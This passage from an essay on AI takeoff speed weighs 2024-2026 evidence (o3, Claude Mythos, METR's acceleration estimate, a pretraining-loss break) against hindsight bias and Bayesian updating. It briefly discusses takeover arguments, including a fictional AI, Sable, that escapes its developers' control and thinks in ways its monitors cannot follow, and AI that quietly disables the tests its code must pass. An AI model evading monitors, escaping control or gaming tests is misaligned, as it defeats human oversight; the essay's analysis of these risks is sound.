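If o3 was a jump, it could reverse most of the update from the quiet years. In Anna's example, five quiet years lowered her belief in abrupt takeoff from 50 percent to 12 percent, assuming the years were independent. A jump in the sixth year would then raise it to 35 percent.

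However, the years probably shared a cause. In the version of the example where they partly did, the quiet years lowered her belief in abrupt takeoff only to 22 percent, and a jump in the sixth year would raise it to 80 percent. Only a jumpy period can contain a jump in that version, so she would conclude that the first five years had been quiet by luck. Someone who treats the quiet years as closely related therefore learns less from them and has to revise their belief more if a jump comes.

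Ben may answer that the cause changed in 2024, when developers began to rely on a new training method. If the new method had its own chance of producing jumps, independent of how the old one had behaved, the jump would raise Anna's belief from 22 percent to 53. But this answer also weakens Ben's case, because it implies that smooth progress under one method is a poor guide to the next. Smooth progress so far would then be a poor guide to what happens if AI systems eventually design their own successors, since that will be a new method too.

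### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had risen in nearly a straight line, by about 15.5 points a year, on the company's version of the capabilities index. Judging from Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos scored about 161 two months later. A gain of eight points would have taken about six months at the earlier rate, so Mythos arrived roughly four months early.

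It is much harder to say whether the trend became steeper. Anthropic calculated that its models had improved 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. With so few models after either starting point, one high score can change the estimate a lot. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

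EfficientZero was also about four months ahead of its trend, and Yudkowsky agreed that a gain of that size did not challenge Christiano's view. By the same standard, Mythos doesn't challenge it much. Mythos deserves somewhat more weight than EfficientZero, an Atari program, because the index covers many abilities and several rich companies are trying to raise their scores on it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke or Anthropic catching up after falling behind. Anthropic might have increased its computing power by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and so might be about five times as large. AI might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd preferred the first two explanations. He noted that outside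 estimates put Mythos in line with the trend on Epoch's public index, though a commenter pointed out that these estimates only rescaled Anthropic's own scores.

Anthropic said it was confident that human research, not help from AI, had produced the gains it could identify. It had interviewed the people involved, who were working with weaker models at the time. It would not publish the details, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

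If Anthropic was right, people who say abrupt takeoff begins only when AI improves itself can't cite Mythos as an example. Mythos fits better with Yudkowsky's older picture, in which one laboratory finds an important idea and moves ahead. But if most of the gain came from a larger budget, it is the sort of progress gradualists expect. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from new ideas and how much from the budget.

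### AI that speeds up AI research

By November 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. METR, an independent AI evaluator, had a team work at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

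METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's finding therefore doesn't contradict what Anthropic said about Mythos, since human research may have started the acceleration and AI may have kept it going. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the explanation largely on trust.

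Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of the team.) Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then with the same computing power:

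speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labor)

For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. In the spring, Todd had cited researcher Ryan Greenblatt's much lower estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive. Todd reckoned this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

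If METR is right, the evidence so far favors gradualists over people who expected little acceleration until AI could do all the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, but people still chose which problems to work on. So AI had begun to speed up research before it could take over the work. Takeoff might also be gradual because experiments can be a bottleneck, in which case Cotra estimates that a tenfold gain in labor only doubles the pace of research.

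But Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that quickly led to explosive growth, gradualists could not count it as a success by Christiano's criterion. Suppose world output starts doubling every year in 2028. If output grew by 3 percent in each of the three years before 2027, it would have to grow by about 83 percent in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling first. So takeoff would almost certainly count as fast, even though METR had measured the acceleration beforehand.

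### A second break or a late arrival

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025, but progress at the leading edge of the field had not doubled in speed twice. Anthropic might have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI. If so, METR measured the 2024 break again at a different company, and neither Anna nor Ben should count it twice.

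In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) offers another reading of METR's data, with both a jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR included. Future scores should help to settle this, because Anthropic's progress should continue along a straight line at the new pace if reasoning models reached it late, but the pace may keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development.

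The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts are growing any faster than before. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Rapid revenue growth still supports the gradual view, since Christiano had predicted that early AI would earn a lot, but the rise in the growth rate adds less support than it seems to.

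Epoch's public index showed no obvious second break in early autumn 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The top score had risen 17 points in the roughly year and a half since o3, slightly below the pace of 14 points a year. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Fable 5.2, with GPT-6 Astra by then at 169. The five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the recent pace, much less than o3's lead over the old trend.

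High scores also did not make these models good employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met its standard for an employee. This matters for Ben because the gradual view is about how much AI changes the world, and an index can overstate that change.

### The break in pretraining loss

The change in pretraining loss in 2026 was much larger. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one, so by November loss was over four years ahead of its old trend, a bigger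 lead than o3 had on the capabilities index.

Under the usual power law, steady growth in computing power would make loss fall by a smaller amount each year, so it would not produce this break. Unless they can explain the break, gradualists who cited smooth declines in loss as evidence for their view have to count it against that view.

One possible explanation is that the old trend was unusually slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and spare computing power in quick succession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. AI Impacts would not count a return to an older trend as a jump. But OpenAI's figures begin with GPT-3.5, so we can't tell from them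 how much of the fall in loss was such a return. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI measured loss.

Loss is an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Loss changed little when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and dramatically in 2026, while the capabilities index showed the bigger break in 2024. Anna and Ben could therefore each find support for their view by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

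Anna could have updated little on smooth loss and still consistently update a lot on this break. Suppose she thought loss had a 90 percent chance of staying smooth if takeoff will be abrupt and a 95 percent chance if it will be gradual. If she started with a 50 percent belief in abrupt takeoff, smooth loss would lower it to 49 percent and a break would raise it to 67 percent. But if she had said smooth loss was no evidence at all, she can't consistently count the break as evidence.

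### Who changed their mind

The published reactions were mostly about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and few people said whether they now found an abrupt takeoff more likely. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Her main concern was that it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had expected. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) described the change in loss as a "remarkable acceleration" and argued for slowing AI development. Neither Cotra nor the paper gave a probability of abrupt takeoff before and after the news, so readers can't check whether they gave the acceleration the same weight as the years of smooth progress.

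Commenting on OpenAI's graph, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted by Mowshowitz). This criticizes forecasters on both sides, including his own. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures. In these comments, neither man claimed the break as a victory for abrupt takeoff.

Some people had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year. Mowshowitz made only a minor update, because he had already made larger ones. He thought anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake beforehand. That doesn't follow, because a person can reasonably give an event a low probability and then change her mind a lot when it happens. To show that Greenblatt had made a mistake, Mowshowitz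 would need to show that the earlier evidence justified a higher estimate.

nostalgebraist came closest to asking for equal treatment. People were attributing Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents, although nobody had given that explanation for OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024. The different explanations could still both be right, because agents were much better by late 2025. But anyone who attributes only the later speed-up to AI needs evidence beyond the shape of the curve, and most of METR's evidence on that point is redacted.

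## How hindsight changes what a theory is taken to have predicted

Few people wrote down how likely they thought an abrupt takeoff was before AI progress sped up in 2024 and 2026. To apply the symmetry test to everyone else, we have to ask what they would have said, and they have to answer from memory. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

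### Remembered forecasts

The best-known experiment, reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students at two Israeli universities estimated in advance the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Nobody told them they would be asked again. Two weeks to several months later, once the trips were over, the researchers asked 119 of them to reproduce their original estimates or, if they had forgotten, to give the ones they would have given at the time. The researchers then asked which outcomes the students thought had happened.

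About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent among those who answered again about two weeks after forecasting and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. Hindsight may therefore distort people's memory less for non-events, such as a year without a leap in AI.

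The researchers also asked 64 students who, like Anna, had made no forecasts what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned the same way. Making forecasts did little to protect the first group, since they couldn't look at what they had written.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. By that line, a student who thought an event had happened would remember a 40 percent forecast as 69 percent, and a 10 percent forecast as 58. A student who thought it hadn't happened would remember 40 percent as 32, and 10 percent as 13. Some points on the line rest on five answers or fewer, and the forecasts were about diplomacy, but we can use the line to see how memory errors of this size would affect Anna. She began at 50 percent and gave a jump a 40 percent chance if takeoff will be abrupt and a 10 percent chance if it will be gradual.

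| What happened | New belief, using the original chances | New belief, using the remembered chances |
|---|---|---|
| A jump | 80% | 54% |
| A quiet year | 40% | 44% |

Hindsight shrinks both updates, but it nearly eliminates the one after a jump, because the jump then seems to have been likely on either view. Gradualists therefore have more reason to distrust their memories when they look back at the breaks of 2024 and 2026 than believers in abrupt takeoff do when they look back at the quiet years.

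Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help much. The CIA (1999) describes an experiment in which people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. People who knew the outcome but were told to answer as if they didn't know it did little better. Researchers also briefed one group on the bias and asked them to compensate for it, but this didn't work.

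The chapter suggests that analysts ask themselves whether the opposite outcome would have surprised them. If Anna says neither a leap nor a quiet year would have surprised her, her forecast was vague. A rival who confidently expected the quiet year should then become more credible relative to her.

### Imagining the opposite result

The symmetry test also requires Anna to consider how she would have treated the opposite evidence. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a very similar instruction. In the first experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about studies of whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in a study whose result they dislike. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had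 reached the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, showed the same pattern.

According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, later laboratory work with students found that considering the opposite also reduces overconfidence and hindsight bias. But Anna's task is harder than that of Lord's participants, who had a study in front of them and only had to reverse its result. She has to imagine a jump that never happened, along with the excitement and arguments that would have followed. Her reaction to a real jump at some other time is usually better evidence than what she imagines, which is why Yudkowsky's comments on AlphaGo Zero and EfficientZero are useful.

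We also can't just ask people how their views have changed. In an earlier version of the death penalty experiment, both sides reported that they had become more extreme. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* recounts that later researchers measured attitudes before and after and found no such change. If anything, the two sides had moved closer together.

### Experts with a theory to defend

Nixon's travels mattered little to most of the students, but people who argue about takeoff have reputations at stake. In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a study of political experts, who also had reputations to protect. He asked some of them to estimate in advance how likely various outcomes were if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. From these estimates he could calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known.

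When events favored the rival view, experts who explained most things by one big theory shifted their beliefs only about 19 percent as far as their own estimates required, while those who drew on many ideas shifted about 59 percent as far. Experts often said they had been almost right when their forecasts failed, but rarely said they had been almost wrong when their forecasts succeeded. They also often explained failed forecasts by saying that the event was merely late or that something unforeseeable had got in the way.

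Both takeoff camps use these defenses. Saying that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet means saying that the event is late. A gradualist who attributes the 2026 break in pretraining loss to OpenAI catching up after two slow years is saying that something unusual got in the way. Either explanation could be true. But would Anna have dismissed a leap in 2022 because AI hadn't reached the threshold? And if loss had stayed on its trend in 2026, would Ben have refused to count that in his favor because the trend was unusually slow?

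Tetlock also found that experts, when recalling past forecasts, overestimated the probability they had given the actual outcome and underestimated the probability their rivals had given it. Suppose Anna said there was a 40 percent chance of a jump if takeoff will be abrupt. After a quiet year, she remembers saying 20 percent, while Ben remembers her saying 70. A listener who initially thought abrupt takeoff was 50 percent likely should lower that to 40 percent using Anna's real figure, 47 percent using the one she remembers, and 25 percent using the one Ben remembers.

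### A warning about foreshadowing

In a published September 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to look back, "nod wisely" and point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. They could even pick GPT-3. He thought that some step in any process is continuous on some level, but that the world can still do discontinuous things to people.

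This is sound as a point about likelihoods, though it could also be a way of dismissing unwelcome evidence before it arrives. Suppose people could find a plausible precursor after 95 percent of abrupt takeoffs and 99 percent of gradual ones. Finding one would then lower a 50 percent belief that the takeoff had been abrupt only to 49 percent. Yudkowsky's examples show why it is more useful to measure what the technology can do. AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. In both cases, measuring performance would have shown a break even though people could have found earlier versions of the technology.

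The warning that one can always find continuity by looking hard enough applies only to precursors that someone picks out afterwards. Christiano named world output as his measure in 2018, so the warning wouldn't apply if output met his criterion for a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky discounted GPT-3 because it wasn't transforming society, so he couldn't give that reason for discounting an early system that was.

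The same caution applies to his side. After a gradual takeoff, people could surely find a week in which some important ability first worked and call that the moment everything changed. They could find such a week after nearly any takeoff, so it would also be nearly worthless as evidence.

### The dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, and that people will get only one real try at making such an AI safe. In *More Was Possible*, her review in *Asterisk*, Collier objected that this case still depends on an abrupt takeoff, which the book mentions in two sentences and never defends. If AI improves gradually, she argued, researchers can learn from the failures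 of systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

She also called the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". One of the book's examples of AI turning out strange is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that professed love for a journalist in 2023. Collier pointed out that such outbursts had since become very rare and that the book didn't mention this. By the symmetry test, if Sydney's behavior was evidence that developers can't control what they build, the later rarity of such outbursts must be some evidence that they can.

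Max Harms of MIRI wrote a rebuttal, and Clara Collier joined the discussion under it. Harms denied that a self-improvement explosion was a key part of the case. In the book's disaster story, the AI can't improve itself much until after people have lost control, and he said Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that the argument doesn't need an explosion. He thought research on today's AI was relevant but insufficient. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, everything people knew about spacecraft would be useful, but they might still get only one chance to deflect it. He answered the point about Sydney by saying that developers had replaced one kind of failure with others, such as AI that quietly disables the tests its code is supposed to pass. That is a proper reply, because he accepts that good behavior would count as evidence and disputes how much of it there is.

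Collier then withdrew part of her charge. Some of her drafts had distinguished a self-improvement explosion from fast takeoff and from other kinds of discontinuity, but she had settled on the most extreme wording, which she now agreed was "not accurate". She still thought the story required a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first general AI and the systems before it. Without one, she found the case for disaster perhaps plausible but nowhere near certain.

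Readers disagreed about whether the book's story contained a jump, even though they could check the text. The AI, called Sable, thinks for sixteen hours overnight and works out how to escape its developers' control. Collier thought it suddenly had new abilities. A commenter thought it had the same abilities to a greater degree because of about three engineering advances, and compared this to the step from GPT-4.5 to o1. He also corrected a detail in Collier's account by noting that the engineers had already designed Sable to reason without words. Another participant replied that her point would still hold with that correction, because Sable still develops a way of thinking that its monitors can't follow and becomes more capable by doing so.

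Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later said that the overnight run was modeled on o3. On the capabilities index, o3 was a little over two years ahead of the index's earlier trend. Anyone who thinks AI progress was smooth despite o3 therefore can't consistently call Sable's step a radical break based on its size alone.

Harms and Collier also disagreed about what Yudkowsky used to argue. Collier wrote that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to change suddenly as it improved itself, and that he now reached the same conclusion from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of writing them by hand. Harms answered that "to my memory" this was never the argument. He recalled Yudkowsky saying that nobody knew how to write down the right values. The old posts are still online, so readers can check what Yudkowsky wrote.

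The philosopher William MacAskill raised an objection close to Collier's. He considered the risk of an AI takeover enormously important, but thought a gradual rise to superintelligence would let people use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Bensinger answered that a gradual takeoff improves the odds about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

In the same reply, Bensinger wrote that MacAskill opposed monitoring computing power and was more or less calling on governments to let companies race ahead. MacAskill said he held neither view. Bensinger later explained that he still partly associated MacAskill with a time when MacAskill worried much less about near-term catastrophes. He also complained, with some reason, that readers who corrected him had shown little interest in whether MacAskill had misdescribed the book.

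Bensinger's use of the olympiad bet is a small example of how a rival's past claims get overstated. He recalled Christiano saying he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent if he lost, and pointed out that Christiano had lost. But Christiano had promised a smaller change for a partial success like the one in 2025.

### Revising a theory without rewriting its past

Yudkowsky and his colleagues can fairly argue that superintelligence would be deadly however it arrives. If so, smooth progress matters less to their conclusion about danger, but it still counts against their older claims about takeoff. In 2017 Bensinger expected that there might be few useful systems before AGI. He can now say that the danger never depended on this, but it was still a poor prediction about the 2020s.

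Smooth progress should leave an estimate of danger unchanged only if disaster is equally likely after an abrupt or a gradual takeoff. Suppose someone gives disaster a 95 percent chance after an abrupt takeoff and 60 percent after a gradual one. If her belief in abrupt takeoff falls from 70 to 50 percent, her overall probability of disaster should fall from about 85 to about 78 percent. Someone who now says she always put both chances at 95 percent should be able to show where she said so before the years of smooth progress.

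Honest revision is harder to tell from a changed account of the past when the theory has several versions. Suppose Anna's 50 percent belief in abrupt takeoff was split between two versions, with 25 percent on each. On the first, rare insights drive all AI progress, and the chance of a jump in any year is 70 percent. On the second, nothing unusual happens before the threshold, and the chance of a jump is 10 percent, the same as on the gradual view. Averaged over the two versions, her chance of a jump if takeoff will be abrupt is still 40 percent.

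| View | Before | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, with early jumps | 25% | 10% |
| Abrupt, with no early signs | 25% | 30% |
| Gradual | 50% | 60% |

After a quiet year, Anna can truthfully say that if takeoff is abrupt, she mostly expects it to come without early signs. That version of the theory has become more probable, but her overall belief in abrupt takeoff has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. If she instead says she held this version all along, she gives it the full 50 percent and leaves it there. She would describe nearly the same theory in both cases, and only a record of what she believed at the start could distinguish them.

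More quiet years could not lower the honest Anna's probability below 33 percent, because they are equally likely under the second version and the gradual view. So a person may revise her theory many times in good faith and keep a fairly strong belief in it. Yudkowsky did this openly when he agreed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from village idiot to Einstein.

### Written likelihoods and blind readers

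The remedy is to write forecasts down, as *Hindsight bias*, the post that follows *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in Yudkowsky's series, advises. The symmetry test requires more than a single probability, so Anna should record the measure, the date, and how likely a jump is on her own view and on her rival's. For example, she might put the chance of a two-year lead over the trend on a named index by the end of 2028 at 30 percent if takeoff will be abrupt and 15 percent if it will be gradual. If she starts out 50 percent confident in abrupt takeoff, she is then committed to 67 percent if the lead appears and 45 percent if it doesn't. Christiano's olympiad bet came close to this, though he stated his new belief about takeoff only for the case in which AI won gold. Anna also has to reread her note afterwards, since the Israeli students made forecasts and still misremembered them.

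For past years, the best substitute is to take passages written before 2019, remove the names, and ask readers with no stake in the dispute how likely a big early jump was according to each passage. Several readers should score each passage separately, and if their scores differ widely, the passage probably didn't predict much. The blogger who audited the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate in 2023 chose the text carefully but knew both the names and the outcomes.

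Hiding the outcomes is harder, because everyone knows roughly how AI developed after 2019. Using a language model trained only on older text would avoid this problem, though its guesses about what a writer meant might be poor. With existing models, researchers can at least check a summary against its source. During the exchange with MacAskill, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked AI models to compare Bensinger's summary with MacAskill's review, and their responses described the summary as inaccurate and unfair.

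### Beliefs that move too much or too little

A record of someone's beliefs over time can also be checked without knowing what evidence she saw. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if a person updates correctly, her beliefs move, on average, by exactly as much as her uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent and zero at certainty.

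The result follows from conservation of expected evidence. Call Anna's present belief p and her next belief q, and write E for an average weighted by probability. Since E(q) = p:

E[(q − p)²] = E(q²) − p²

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E(q²) − p²

The first line is her expected movement and the second is the expected fall in her uncertainty. The two are equal, and so are their totals over many updates.

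Suppose that in a four-year period, the first and third years are quiet and there is a jump in both the second and the fourth. Anna starts at 50 percent and treats the years as independent. Here are three ways she might respond.

| How Anna updates | Her belief in abrupt takeoff | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, by her own likelihoods | 50, 40, 73, 64, 88% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
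| Counts jumps, ignores quiet years | 50, 50, 80, 80, 94% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Overreacts to everything | 50, 25, 75, 40, 80% | 0.60 | 0.09 |

In the third row, Anna's beliefs moved more than six times as much as the fall in her uncertainty justifies. Someone who starts at 50 percent and updates correctly should expect a total movement of only 0.25, even if she eventually becomes certain. In the second row, Anna became nearly certain with too little movement, because her updates all went in the same direction.

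One short series can't prove much, though, because the two figures have to match only on average, and they differ even in the first row. A researcher would need many independent series. A hundred people's beliefs about takeoff wouldn't provide them, because those people would all be responding to the same few events. It would be better to follow each person's forecasts on many separate questions. A simpler check for one-sided updating like Anna's is whether her changes average about zero across those questions.

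The test also requires a record of each belief from the time Anna held it. If she reconstructs the series in 2026, hindsight will probably make her early beliefs seem closer to her later ones than they were, and the swings that the test is meant to detect may disappear.
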